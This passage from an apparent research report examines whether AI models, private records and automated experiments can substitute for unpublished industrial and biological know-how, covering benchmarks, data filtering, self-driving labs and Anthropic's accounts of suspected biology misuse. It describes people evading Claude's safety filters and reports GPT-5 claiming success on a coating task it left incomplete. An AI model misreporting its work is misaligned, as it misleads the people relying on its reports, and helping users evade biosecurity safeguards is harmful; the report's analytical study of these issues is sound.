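Participants in Active Site's trial used models trained mostly on public text. A drug company can also train a model on its own batch logs, procedures and failure reports, which contain much of the know-how that outsiders lack. How much this helps depends partly on what the staff wrote down. Most of the published evidence is test scores, and very little comes from working factories.

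### What a model can learn from records

During fine-tuning, the model reads part of a company record and predicts what comes next, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual text more likely. After training on thousands of these records, the model's answers start to resemble what the company's staff would write.

A model trained on private data learns simple facts, such as which pump feeds which tank, and can also learn local conventions. If brewers at one site write "boil normal" unless something goes badly wrong, a model trained on their logs and on how each batch turned out may learn that the phrase means very little.

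The most useful information in the records is probably how settings relate to results, such as which temperatures tend to come before a bad batch. But records of ordinary work are poor evidence of what causes what. Suppose 100 of a brewery's 1,000 batches start fermenting slowly. The brewers add extra yeast to 90 of them, which saves 45. The other 45 fail, as do the 10 slow batches the brewers miss, but none of the 900 normal batches fail. In the logs, half of the batches with extra yeast fail, compared with about 1% of those without it. A model that learned only this pattern would wrongly advise against the yeast. It could avoid this mistake if the brewers had also recorded which batches started slowly.

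Records from a well-run factory can be the least informative because they contain little variation. If every Intel factory uses a cooling hose of the same length, perfect records still can't show what a different length would do. Wong (2026), in *AI and TCAD for Inverse Design and Defect Discovery*, describes a similar problem with chip defects. Examples of failure are scarce because a new process has a low yield but makes few chips, while a mature process makes many chips but few bad ones. To understand the defects fully, a model would also need three-dimensional data from inside the chips, which Wong says is almost impossible to get.

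Fine-tuning can't supply information nobody recorded. If a model had been trained on every log from the original Fogbank plant, its training data would have contained no warning about the impurity, because apparently nobody there knew that it mattered. The model might have inferred the cause from general chemistry, but the logs would have contributed only clues.

### Fine-tuning or retrieval?

A retrieval system is easier to keep up to date than a fine-tuned model. When a factory changes a procedure, it can replace the document, whereas a fine-tuned model may keep giving the old advice until someone retrains it. Staff can also check which document an answer came from. But a retrieval system has to find the right passage for each question, and no single passage contains a pattern that only shows up across ten thousand logs.

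*A Generalizable Framework for Building Executable Domain-Specific LLMs under Data Scarcity* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on software that simulates chip manufacturing and transistor behaviour. Engineers control the software with scripts, and companies keep their real scripts confidential because these can reveal their processes. Nvidia's earlier ChipNeMo adapted language models to chip design but was not built for these scripts.

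The team had no access to private scripts, so they used a language model to turn manuals, textbooks and training documents into about 1.5 million questions and answers. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on this data, then tested several models on 264 questions written by experts, with and without a retrieval system that searched the same kinds of documents.

| Model | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
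|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.6% | 58.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after fine-tuning | 85.6% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 50.0% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 46.6% | Not reported |

The small model gained 33 points from retrieval and 61 from fine-tuning on much the same material. The comparison probably overstates the advantage of fine-tuning, since some of the 1.5 million practice questions must have been similar to the 264 test questions.

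Adding retrieval to the fine-tuned model made it much worse. For example, when asked for the equations behind two kinds of simulation, the model wrote them out without retrieval, but with retrieval it answered that they were equations 36 and 38, numbers it had copied from a manual. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to poorly targeted search results and the small model's weak reasoning. DeepSeek V3, which is far larger, benefited from retrieval, so the harm may not extend to today's leading models, which can also run several searches and discard useless results.

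The choice of training material also mattered. An early version was trained on about 340,000 questions, heavily weighted towards operating the software. It often answered physics questions with software commands, so it got only 10.6% of the general physics questions right, compared with 90.9% for GPT-4o. A model fine-tuned only on a factory's operating procedures might similarly give instructions when asked for an explanation.

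All of this material was public. Private records would presumably give a fine-tuned model a larger advantage over a general model not trained on them, but they would also be messier than a textbook. The experiment shows that training on specialised documents can help a lot, but it did not measure how much a company's own files would add.

### What did GPT-Rosalind gain?

OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a specialised model released in June 2026, to drug companies and research institutes that pass its checks. OpenAI made it by training its general model, GPT-5.5, further on life-science data.

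Labwork Bench uses real laboratory protocols to test whether a model can predict how a change to the procedure would affect the result. This is close to testing whether a model knows how settings affect results. The data are proprietary, so a model shouldn't have seen the answers in public text. OpenAI reports that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 55.8%.

Only the test data are known to be private, so this may not be a gain from private training data. OpenAI describes the training data as "related to beneficial life sciences capability" and doesn't say whether any of it was private. The model may have learned the habits of the laboratories that supplied the test if the training data came from them too, but if the data came from published papers, the result would mean that more public science helps a model with unpublished protocols. The second explanation would be much more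 worrying for a company that relies on secrecy.

Part of the gain may also come from fewer refusals. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to answer sophisticated biology questions that GPT-5.5 might refuse, while still refusing malicious requests. OpenAI doesn't report how many Labwork Bench questions either model refused. It also doesn't give the number of questions, so outsiders can't work out how easily chance could produce a 7-point difference.

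The model's other results were mixed. It gained 9 points on the unpublished protocols of TroubleshootingBench, but scored about 1 point lower than GPT-5.5 on the published ones in ProtocolQA, a difference of only one question out of 108. Its score on the virology test fell from 53.7% to 51.2%. OpenAI had not trained it specifically on virology, so this is some evidence that specialised training doesn't automatically help with neighbouring subjects.

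Exact predictions remained very hard even after the extra training. On the private protein-binding test, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 solved about 3% of the problems with four attempts at each, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5, so its predictions could not replace the measurements.

OpenAI's current product page, *Rosalind*, advertises a 53.7% increase in "performance per token" on a genomics test. Tokens are the pieces of text a model produces as it works. Most of the increase comes from using 31% fewer tokens, as accuracy rose only from 20.4% to 21.6%. Using fewer tokens saves customers money, but it doesn't mean the model has more knowledge.

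OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* reports that the pharmaceutical company Novo Nordisk uses the model, but gives no figures for time saved or for better experimental results. A company could measure the benefit by giving the model to a random half of its teams and comparing how many experiments worked in each half.

### The three LifeSciBench scores

OpenAI has published three pairs of scores for the same two models on LifeSciBench, a test of realistic research work.

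| Figure | GPT-Rosalind | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| System card, labelled as a first-attempt pass rate | 63.4% | 58.8% |
| Average score in the later paper | 57.6% | 51.9% |
| Pass rate in the later paper | 36.1% | 25.7% |

The test has 750 tasks, written by 173 scientists with PhDs and industry experience. Each task resembles a request to a knowledgeable colleague, such as analysing data from a tumour and recommending a treatment. The scientists also wrote a marking scheme for each task, with 25 criteria on average. According to OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026), the average score gives partial credit, while the pass rate counts only answers that earn at least 70% of the marks.

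This explains the gap between the last two rows. If a model scores 60%, 66% and 90% on three tasks, its average is 72% and it passes one of them. Adding 5 points to each score raises the average to 77% and the number of passes to two. GPT-Rosalind can therefore lead by 6 points in average score and by 10 points in pass rate.

The system card's figures are harder to explain, because their label suggests a pass rate but they are much closer to the average scores. They may be averages from an earlier version of the tasks or the marking. A different version of GPT-Rosalind can't fully explain the difference, because GPT-5.5's figure also changed, by about 7 points. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, but GPT-Rosalind, the specialised model, leads on all three measures.

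*LifeSciBench*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues, reports that the specialised model GPT-Rosalind passed 45.1% of text-only tasks but 28.1% of those with attached files or web links, while GPT-5.5 passed 29.9% and 21.9%. GPT-Rosalind's lead therefore shrank from 15 percentage points to 6 when the answer depended on reading files. A company's records are mostly files of this kind, such as tables, images and instrument readings, so giving a model access to them doesn't ensure that it will use them correctly.

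GPT-Rosalind improved most at explaining mechanisms, designing experiments and criticising evidence. It hardly improved at producing exact constructions, such as a ready-to-use DNA design. On 109 tasks it earned at least half of the marks on average but rarely passed. It often found relevant evidence on these tasks but missed a constraint or left a calculation unfinished. Such answers could still help an experienced scientist, who can spot the gap, but are less useful to someone who needs a complete answer.

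OpenAI had good reasons to build a test of practical work, but it also made three of the five models in the comparison and says it uses LifeSciBench to guide development. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that readers should keep OpenAI's role in mind. They also say the scores don't measure the effect on real research, where a scientist can ask follow-up questions and run another experiment. Allowing follow-up questions might raise the scores, but work in a real laboratory would bring problems that no marking scheme covers.

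### When do private data keep their advantage?

A specialised model can lose its lead quickly. In early 2024 Wong's group fine-tuned open models on 7,000 examples, each pairing an English description of a tiny transistor with the matching simulation file. The tuned Llama 2 outperformed GPT-4, which did poorly even when the prompt included examples. By July, when the group was preparing the final version of its paper, OpenAI's newer GPT-4o could do the task well with only examples in the prompt.

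Wong gives no scores, and the task was narrow. The examples also came from a computer program, so they contained no factory's secrets. They taught the model to write a certain kind of file, which a better general model could learn from a few samples. Wang and colleagues' later result, in which GPT-4o scored only 46.6%, doesn't contradict this, because their test covered several pieces of software and gave the general models no worked examples. GPT-4o was also old by the time the paper came out, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a fine-tuned model would do against the leading models of late 2026.

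GPT-Rosalind-5.5 may have had a similarly short lead on TroubleshootingBench, where it scored 53%. Three months later GPT-6 Astra, a general model, correctly answered about 57% of the questions it attempted. The comparison is rough because Astra refused about 15% of the questions, and those may have been harder. OpenAI still made GPT-Rosalind-6 in October, so it evidently thinks specialised training improves newer models too.

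A better general model can match one trained on private data in skills and in anything that follows from public science. It cannot work out which of two identical columns came from which sensor, or how a particular batch turned out in 2019. It would also have trouble with exact settings that depend on the quirks of one machine, and with changes a factory made last week. Private data probably keep their advantage longest where they consist of measurements that nobody could derive, taken from a process that keeps changing. But such details are often useless elsewhere. For example, the water treatment that suits the brewery in Mills River would be wrong in California.

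Outsiders can sometimes replace private measurements with simulated ones. Wong trained models on simulated electronic devices and used them to infer hidden properties of real devices from electrical tests. The first attempts gave absurd answers, such as layers metres thick, because real measurements contain noise and defects that the simulation left out. Adding artificial noise and changing the models' design made the answers plausible. A later model adjusted a simulation's settings to match real devices about as well as Wong had by hand, a task that had taken tens of hours even with a decade of experience.

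This worked because the physics of these devices is well understood and the group had some real measurements to check against. Simulations of living cells are generally less reliable, so a drug company's records would be harder to replace with simulations.

Companies can also make their records more useful by combining them. If one factory always uses a short hose and another always uses a long one, neither factory's data can show whether the length matters, but the combined data might. The chip makers who merged their sensor data benefited in this way.

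Federated learning lets companies train a shared model on their private records without handing them over. Each company trains a copy of the model on its own computers and sends back only the changes to the model's internal numbers. A coordinator combines the changes, usually by averaging them, and sends out the updated model for another round. The changes can still reveal something about the records unless the companies take further precautions.

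Federated learning doesn't fix problems in the records. Two companies may use the same name for different measurements, or differ in so many ways that nobody can tell which difference affected the result. In the hose example, the two factories probably also have different pumps.

### Can a model find the rules that experts don't mention?

In the tutoring study by Cho and colleagues, guidance that a model drew from experts' replies helped novices more than a framework based on interviews with experts. The researchers put as many conversations as would fit into the model's prompt instead of fine-tuning it. They got similar results when they used retrieval to give it access to a larger set. So a company might be able to extract some unwritten rules from its records without training a model.

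The content of the guidance helps explain the finding. The interview framework listed encouraging the pupil as only one of ten strategies a tutor could choose. The model's guidance made it a separate instruction, to start by acknowledging the pupil's effort and end with encouragement. The experts had therefore put this part of their knowledge into words but had not conveyed how much it mattered. That is closer to Collins's mismatched salience than to knowledge that nobody can state.

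The format of the guidance also mattered. When the researchers required the model to use three steps, like the interview framework, its advantage disappeared. Novices with that version scored 0.46 points below the experts, about the same as those with the interview framework. An organisation that made a model fill in its standard template could lose the same advantage.

These records were also unusually informative because the model could compare a novice's and an expert's replies to the same mistake. A factory rarely has an expert and a beginner run the same batch. Comparing good batches with bad ones might provide some of the same information, but such batches usually differ in many other respects.

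A model could question staff about what the records leave out. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that interviews employees to learn what an undocumented data table means. After each answer, it updates its description of the table, looks for gaps and chooses whether to question the same person again or someone else. In 864 simulations, it recovered the complete description 94.9% of the time. It could do so without speaking to the one specialist who knew everything, because colleagues had picked up parts of the answer.

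The employees were also language models, and the researchers had given them facts to pass on. The simulation therefore tested whether the system could find knowledge that was scattered around a company but already in words. A real brewer might not know why he lowered the heat, or might not want to tell a machine. The system could still be useful for what Collins calls relational knowledge, which people could state if someone asked the right question. Zuin and colleagues used simulations partly because real case studies are hard to obtain.

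### What happens when the text is missing?

Comparisons between specialised and general models rarely isolate the effect of the data, because developers change other things at the same time. The clearest causal evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O’Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026), which removed text about dual-use biology, meaning biology with both beneficial and harmful uses, before training language models from scratch. It compared these with a model trained in the same way on the unfiltered text, so any large difference in the models' knowledge must have come from the missing documents.

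The researchers tested the models on harmless multiple-choice questions about background knowledge related to biological threats. EleutherAI, the research group that led the project, reports in its summary *Deep Ignorance* that the best filtered models did little better than random guessing on these questions, and about as well as the ordinary model on unrelated subjects.

When the researchers put relevant text into the prompt, the filtered models did nearly as well as the ordinary one. Filtering the training data had limited what the models knew, but it had much less effect on their ability to understand text they were given. Keeping a company's records out of a model's training data therefore does very little to protect them from anyone who can give the model those records.

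Even when given the text, the filtered models did slightly worse than the ordinary model. EleutherAI suggests that the best results may need both stored knowledge and the document. This fits Polanyi's view that understanding a text depends on what the reader already knows, although the gap was small.

Later retraining restored only part of the knowledge that filtering had kept out of the model, but EleutherAI doesn't expect filtering to withstand an unlimited supply of good data. In August 2025, OpenAI ran a worst-case test of its open model gpt-oss-120b and concluded that the model stayed below the company's "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk.

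The filtering experiment supports the idea that unpublished know-how can limit a model, but it probably overstates the effect of ordinary industrial secrecy. The models were far smaller than today's leading ones and had no training in step-by-step reasoning, so a stronger model might have worked out some of the answers. The filter also removed most of the text on a whole subject. When a company keeps only its batch logs private, the related textbooks, papers and patents are still public, which gives a model much more to reason from.

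## Can AI rediscover know-how by running experiments?

Even if a company keeps its batch logs out of a model's training data, a rival can still look for the company's process settings by experiment. Whoever first found those settings did so largely by trying things and measuring the results. An algorithm or a language model can direct the same kind of search, as engineers do when they raise a chip factory's yield.

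### How the loop works

The search repeats four steps: choose settings, run a trial, measure the result, and update a prediction of how the settings affect the result.

Suppose a baker wants the best oven temperature for a loaf, and tasters score each loaf out of 10. Loaves baked at 180, 200 and 220°C score 4, 7 and 6. A parabola through those three points peaks at 205°C, with a predicted score of about 7.1, so the baker tries 205°C next. The baker then refits the curve with the new score and uses it to choose another temperature.

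Many automated systems use Bayesian optimisation, which predicts a score for each untried setting and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. It may try 240°C before 205°C because three loaves provide almost no information about 240°C and the result could be surprisingly good.

The search gets much harder as the number of settings grows. With five possible values for each, two settings have 25 combinations and eleven have about 49 million. Nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of 49 million combinations, so the searcher needs a way to ignore almost all of them.

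### The chip-etching game

*Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest between engineers and algorithms at this kind of search, run by the equipment maker Lam Research. Players had to etch a deep, narrow hole by choosing 11 settings, such as pressure, power and temperature. They used a simulator because real wafers would have been expensive and too variable for a fair contest. Each recipe cost a notional $1,000, and each batch of recipes another $1,000. The winner was whoever met all the targets at the lowest total cost.

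Six engineers with PhDs played, three senior and three junior. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the junior ones for the same progress, and the best engineer reached the target for $105,000. The engineers improved quickly at first, then struggled to get all the measurements right at once.

The algorithms were three kinds of Bayesian optimisation with no prior information about etching. Each made 100 attempts, starting each one with 32 random recipes, and only 13 of the 300 attempts beat the best engineer. The researchers let one losing attempt continue, and it reached the target at a cost of $739,000.

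The prices were somewhat unfair to the algorithms. After the random start, the algorithms submitted one recipe at a time, at $2,000 each, while the engineers submitted an average of four at a time, at $1,250 each. But even at the engineers' price, the long attempt would have cost more than four times as much as the best engineer's.

The researchers then had the best engineer start the search and an algorithm finish it. The algorithm received the engineer's results so far and a narrower range for the settings. With the best algorithm and the best-timed handover, the median total cost was $52,000, about half of what the engineer had spent alone. Handing over too early left the algorithm with too little information, while handing over too late meant the engineer had already spent money on slow final adjustments that the algorithm could have made more cheaply.

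### Why the early stage needs knowledge

In Silicon Semiconductor's *A hybrid approach optimises semiconductor process development*, one of the researchers said the algorithms "just got lost" at first because they had no map to follow.

The results show that a large part of the engineer's contribution was knowing which recipes to rule out. A random recipe from the full range had a 0.003% chance of meeting the target, or about 1 in 33,000. Within the engineer's narrower range, the chance was 0.27%, 90 times higher. Someone picking recipes at random from the narrower range would have beaten the engineer's cost about 13% of the time, more often than any of the three algorithms did on the full range.

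An engineer may need years to learn this but can write it down as a short list of minimum and maximum values. A rival who gets such a list, or an old recipe, can start close to the target, where algorithms do well. Kanarik and colleagues expect the final stage to make up most of the work when a factory only needs to retune a process for another machine. CXMT was in roughly that position once it had Samsung's recipe.

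Looser targets would have the opposite effect, because they would leave less fine-tuning for an algorithm to do. Someone who only wants a rough version of a product would still need to know where to start.

### A language model in place of the engineer

Lam's algorithms started with no knowledge, but a language model is trained on textbooks and papers about many processes, so it might be able to replace the engineer in the early stage. Two experiments from 2026 tested language models on simpler searches.

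*Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) tested models on a simulated coating process that builds a film one very thin layer at a time. The model had to choose how long to expose the surface to each of two chemicals. Too short an exposure leaves the layer incomplete, but beyond a certain point a longer one adds almost nothing. In one slow version of the process, GPT-5 needed 8 trials on average when its starting guess was two seconds, and 18 when it was 0.2 seconds. From the worse guess, it also tended to stop too soon, and its layers averaged 86% of full growth instead of 99%. It reported success every time. GPT-5's evident understanding of the process did not fully make up for a bad starting guess.

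In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a robot mix food colouring and water to match the way a target mixture absorbed light. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 chose the mixtures in three runs, and Bayesian optimisation chose them in three others. Each run had 48 trials.

| Target | Trials needed by Claude Opus 5 | Trials needed by Bayesian optimisation |
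|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21 |
| 2 | 23 | 34 |
| 3 | 11 | No match in 48 |

The researchers did not tell Opus that it was mixing colours, so its lead did not come from knowing about dyes. It began with equal amounts of all four liquids and then tried each liquid alone, whereas Bayesian optimisation spent its first 12 trials on random mixtures. Opus was 11 trials ahead on each of the first two targets, so a better start could explain most of that lead. Luck could also explain some of it, since each method was run only once per target.

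Opus seems to have contributed general skill at planning experiments, which is useful for almost any process and doesn't depend on a company's secrets. Neither experiment tested whether a model could succeed at a search as large as Lam's.

### A film recipe that people could learn from

The dye robot was a simple self-driving laboratory, meaning automated equipment connected to software that chooses the next experiment. *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films* (Wakabayashi, Ogawa and colleagues, 2026) describes a more advanced one at the Japanese company NTT, which made thin films of gallium oxide, a material for power electronics. Bayesian optimisation chose the temperature, the power and the flow of two gases. The system then used light to measure how disordered each film was, with a lower score meaning a better film. Staff still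 had to load the wafers and carry the finished films to the measuring equipment.

The best film came on run 56 of 66 and scored 182, compared with a previous best of 280 for films made by the same method. Bayesian optimisation found the recipe but didn't show why it worked, so the researchers trained a second model on the 66 results and examined how its predictions changed with each setting. The settings acted mostly independently, except that the best amount of oxygen depended somewhat on the temperature. This suggested tuning the settings one at a time, then adjusting temperature and oxygen together. A person who followed this rule by hand matched 182 after 65 runs and reached 163 after 85.

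So an automated search can produce know-how that people can write down and use without the machine. It is less clear how much the rule helped. Engineers often work this way already, and those in Lam's game changed only one or two settings at a time in 95% of their recipes. Nobody repeated the film search by hand without the rule, and the person beat the algorithm's score only after using more runs than the algorithm did.

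The system reached its best score in about 8 working days. Wakabayashi and colleagues estimate that the person's 65 runs would take about 22 days without automation. The number of runs was similar, so most of the time saved came from doing more runs per day. An unguided person might have needed many more runs, but a rival who copied only the algorithm, without the automation, would miss much of the benefit.

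### Results from biology

OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes an attempt to use GPT-5 to improve a standard laboratory method. The researchers used fixed prompts and gave the model no scientific hints. GPT-5 proposed 8 to 10 variations of one stage of the method in each of five rounds. Scientists tested them, and the next prompt included the best results. The other stage had a single round.

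The improved method was 79 times as efficient as the original. Most of the gain came from the stage with only one round, so a good suggestion contributed more than repeated learning from results.

The first tests measured each variation only once, and many of the best results shrank when the scientists retested them. This tends to happen when people pick the best of many noisy results, because the top score is usually due partly to luck. If ten identical loaves get slightly different scores, the top one will look like an improvement, and the baker may spend the next round copying a loaf that was no better than the rest. The 79-fold figure is more reliable because it comes from repeated experiments.

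A later project used robots on a much larger scale to improve cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with machinery extracted from cells instead of with living cells (Smith, Wong and colleagues, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*). GPT-5 designed the mixtures, and an automated laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks made and tested about 36,000 of them in six months. The cost of making a harmless fluorescent protein fell to $422 per gram, 40% below the previous best of $698, and each litre yielded 27% more protein.

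People still did much of the work. They wrote the robots' programs, prepared the materials and changed solutions that the machines couldn't dispense accurately. Results from supposedly identical samples varied by more than 40% at first, and these changes brought the typical variation down to 17%. Without the changes, GPT-5 would have been learning partly from dispensing errors.

Performance jumped in the fourth round, but by then the staff had improved the cell extract and the DNA. They had also given GPT-5 internet access, more detailed data and a new paper describing the previous best recipe. So many changes at once make it impossible to tell how much the model had learned from its own experiments.

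One result comes close to a direct test of rediscovery. Before GPT-5 saw that paper, it had suggested several ingredients that were critical to the paper's cost savings. Some of its more than 20 suggestions were likely to be right by chance, but it had also correctly identified which expensive ingredients it needed to replace, which is harder to explain by luck.

### Tuning one step and joining many

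The film and protein projects each tuned a single step and could measure the result quickly. A factory has to make many steps work together, often on a larger scale.

Changing the container can sharply reduce a recipe's yield. Smith and colleagues' cheapest mixture made about 3 grams of protein per litre in small tubes, but only 0.3 grams in the same volume of liquid in the plates that the robots used for most tests. The difference was probably due to oxygen. When the team used another of its best mixtures to make twelve other proteins, a standard test detected only six. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the results cover one protein and one system, and that the work still needs experienced operators. A company moving from tubes to tanks would probably have to run the loop again at each size, with more expensive trials.

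Steps can also affect one another. If three steps each have ten possible settings and are independent, 30 trials are enough to test every setting. But if the best setting for each step depends on the other two, there are 1,000 combinations to consider.

At the $52,000 per step from Lam's game, tuning 600 steps separately would cost about $31 million, or roughly 3% of what Samsung spent developing its memory process. The comparison is crude, because Lam's figure comes from one simulated step and leaves out salaries and equipment costs. Still, it suggests that tuning the steps one by one is a small part of developing a process.

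A search is also limited to the settings that someone has thought to vary. A search over temperatures and times would not have revealed that Fogbank needed an impurity, because the purity of the ingredients would have been the same in every trial. *AP‐Lab* describes an automated system that makes magnetic particles on a pilot scale, between the laboratory and the factory, using search conditions suggested by skilled engineers. *Artificial intelligence and automation in enzyme engineering*, a 2026 review, reports that experts still have to define the goals and design the tests before the automated experiments begin. Most systems also can't recover on their own when an instrument drifts or a device fails.

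Unlike Lam's algorithms, a language model can suggest new things to vary, as GPT-5 did with ingredients. But it would have to identify something as obscure as the length of a cooling hose as a possible factor before it could propose a test.

Choosing the wrong measurement can be just as misleading. A loop that improves a medicine's yield may make the medicine worse in ways nobody measures, and a quick laboratory score might not expose a problem like the one with Eprex.

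Living cells are harder to experiment on because they take time to grow. According to *A data-driven evaluation of optimization techniques in cell culture media*, the liquid that feeds cells typically has 20 to 50 ingredients that interact in poorly understood ways, and each trial needs costly materials and a long incubation. Twenty ingredients, each at one of three concentrations, make about 3.5 billion combinations. The dye robot finished a trial every five minutes. If each trial took two weeks, a search with 56 consecutive runs, like NTT's, would take more than two years. A laboratory can save time by running many trials at once, but it needs more equipment and can't use the results of one trial to plan others in the same batch.

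### More ideas than tests

AI is speeding up the planning of experiments much more than the running of them. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) cites a chemistry project in which people spent 34.7 hours reasoning about 160 experiments, compared with about one hour for an AI agent. The agent also doubled the rate of experiments, but someone still had to provide the laboratory.

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in many fields and found that bottlenecks were moving to physical experiments and checking. According to Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research in the past two years, and 41% said they had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses.

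The figures are the scientists' own impressions, and most of them did not report a larger backlog. The researchers also recruited people through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. But the shift makes sense, because a model can produce a hypothesis in seconds, while the experiment to test it takes as long as before.

Robots could ease the bottleneck, but only for some kinds of work. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that laboratories can mostly automate certain chemistry experiments, but that work with animals is much harder to automate. He also said that automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive. A commercial cloud laboratory runs experiments for remote customers, who could avoid buying robots but would still have to pay for the trials and use a process the laboratory could handle.

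The shortage of testing limits how far a model can replace unpublished know-how. If a model lists 20 possible reasons for a failed batch, its user may have to run 20 tests to find the right one. A better model might rank the right reason third, saving 17 tests. That could make a difficult search feasible, especially when each test takes weeks. But the user still needs a way to run the other three tests and tell which one worked. Even a working laboratory was not enough for most of Active Site's novices.

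## Who already holds the know-how, and what controls its spread?

A process engineer at a vaccine company can look up the right settings in the batch log instead of finding them by experiment. Unpublished know-how limits only the people who lack it, so the same model could matter a great deal to one user and hardly at all to another.

| User | Usually has | Often lacks | What a model might add |
|---|---|---|---|
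| Novice | Time and an internet connection | Technique, judgement and a laboratory | Plans, explanations and help with common failures |
| Trained scientist | Skill in one field, and usually a laboratory | Experience of other fields and of production | Advice outside that field, faster analysis and writing |
| Company insider | One company's records and some of its unwritten habits | Knowledge of the steps that colleagues run | Help with interpreting and adapting the records |
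| State | Money, staff and laboratories | In some cases, relevant experience and teams that share what they learn | Speed, and perhaps fewer failed trials |

Only novices have taken part in a large laboratory trial, and models made no detectable difference to how many of them finished. The evidence about everyone else comes mostly from history and a few individual cases.

Unlike most people, insiders can give a model the information it lacks. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiment, giving a model missing information worked nearly as well as training it on that information. But an insider rarely knows the whole process, and even with a nearly complete recipe, CXMT needed years to make a product.

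A government doesn't automatically have the know-how. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that most covert programmes start with little or no relevant expertise. She thinks that AI may help experts diagnose problems, but that they would still have to test its advice in the laboratory. A state can usually afford those tests, but a person working alone often can't.

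A few cases outside biology show what models can add for people who already have some expertise. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes four groups that already had expertise and hardware and used Claude to write software for conventional weapons. One group, in Yemen, used Claude in place of software engineers on a guided rocket. Its test firing apparently failed, and within hours the group was asking Claude what had gone wrong. Claude could do the engineers' work because it was code, but the group still had to build and fire the rocket itself.

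### Five scientists and a chatbot

The same report, published in September 2026, includes five cases of scientists using Claude for biology that could have supported weapons work. Anthropic believes no private company had previously published evidence of this kind about its own platform.

In May 2026 Anthropic's safety filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would alter a mosquito-borne virus to study whether it could become more harmful. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave AI model access to dozens of life scientists in countries where Claude isn't available. It banned the accounts and informed governments and other AI companies. The operator returned within days and later changed the platform to send biology questions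 to other companies' models, which refused less often. Claude also helped edit written results from the virus research, so Anthropic infers that the project had gone beyond a proposal.

Another researcher spent weeks planning bird flu experiments and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. The filters confined this work to Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic estimates that the help was limited and "primarily clerical", but it counts study design, which most scientists would probably call research, as clerical work.

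The filters did not block a grant application about poxviruses, because the project was about weakening a virus. Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, the experiments and the statistics.

The last two researchers used Claude to study or redesign venoms and toxins, mostly with medical aims. One worked for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the identity of certain proteins vague in its progress reports. Anthropic's filter mostly did not interfere with either researcher's work, because the company had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons, and these were experts working on new compounds. Anthropic banned their accounts for using Claude from countries where it isn't offered.

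### Why the cases don't show a weapons programme

Anthropic writes of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm." The New York Times reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company withheld their names and countries, partly because it was unsure of their aims. The article's headline is stronger than the evidence, because the scientists' intent is uncertain and Claude helped with most of the work in three of the five cases.

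All five projects could have had legitimate uses, such as vaccines, painkillers or early warning of a dangerous natural strain. The researchers hid their location, but that is weak evidence of a sinister purpose, because anyone in a country without access to Claude has to do so to use it. The military institute and the deliberately vague progress reports are more suspicious, though a confidential medical project could involve both.

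Even a full and honest account from the scientists might not settle the question. Anthropic points out that the Soviet weapons programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic science or defence work. Conversely, a military laboratory may really be working on a vaccine.

The cases provide even less evidence about success. Anthropic could read the conversations but couldn't see into the laboratories, and much of what it read was plans and requests for funding. It reports no evidence that anyone made a weapon. It also can't tell what these scientists would have achieved without Claude, since they already had training and, in several cases, apparently suitable laboratories. Using Claude to write a grant application in an hour saves a lot of time, but scientists at a poxvirus laboratory could presumably have written one without it.

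Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable. In 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Anthropic does not describe Claude supplying a company's secret or rescuing a failed production process in any of the five cases. But the cases do show that some trained scientists find these models useful enough to go to considerable trouble to get them. This is a good reason to run trials with trained people, as Chan and colleagues suggested.

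### Vetting the customers

Anthropic concludes from these cases that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. OpenAI already does this with GPT-Rosalind, its specialised biology model, which at first was available only to approved organisations in the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) requires organisations to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have proper safety oversight, and keep the model on secure systems that only approved users can reach. In September 2026 OpenAI opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide.

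OpenAI checks that applicants are who they claim to be and have a credible use for the model. Customers must then limit access to staff who need it and take precautions against misuse by insiders. OpenAI monitors how customers use the model and can withdraw their access.

OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to refuse fewer biology questions. It also decided not to use automated monitors to block the model's unsafe answers in real time, although it does so for its widely available models. Vetting customers has replaced some of the filtering, so approving the wrong customer could do more damage.

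OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* now describes two levels of access. The Discovery tier offers the older model for everyday scientific work, with stricter monitoring. The Research tier adds the newest model for organisations that pass a further review. OpenAI runs a separate scheme for vetted organisations that want to do biology with its general models. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced another for approved developers and US government partners.

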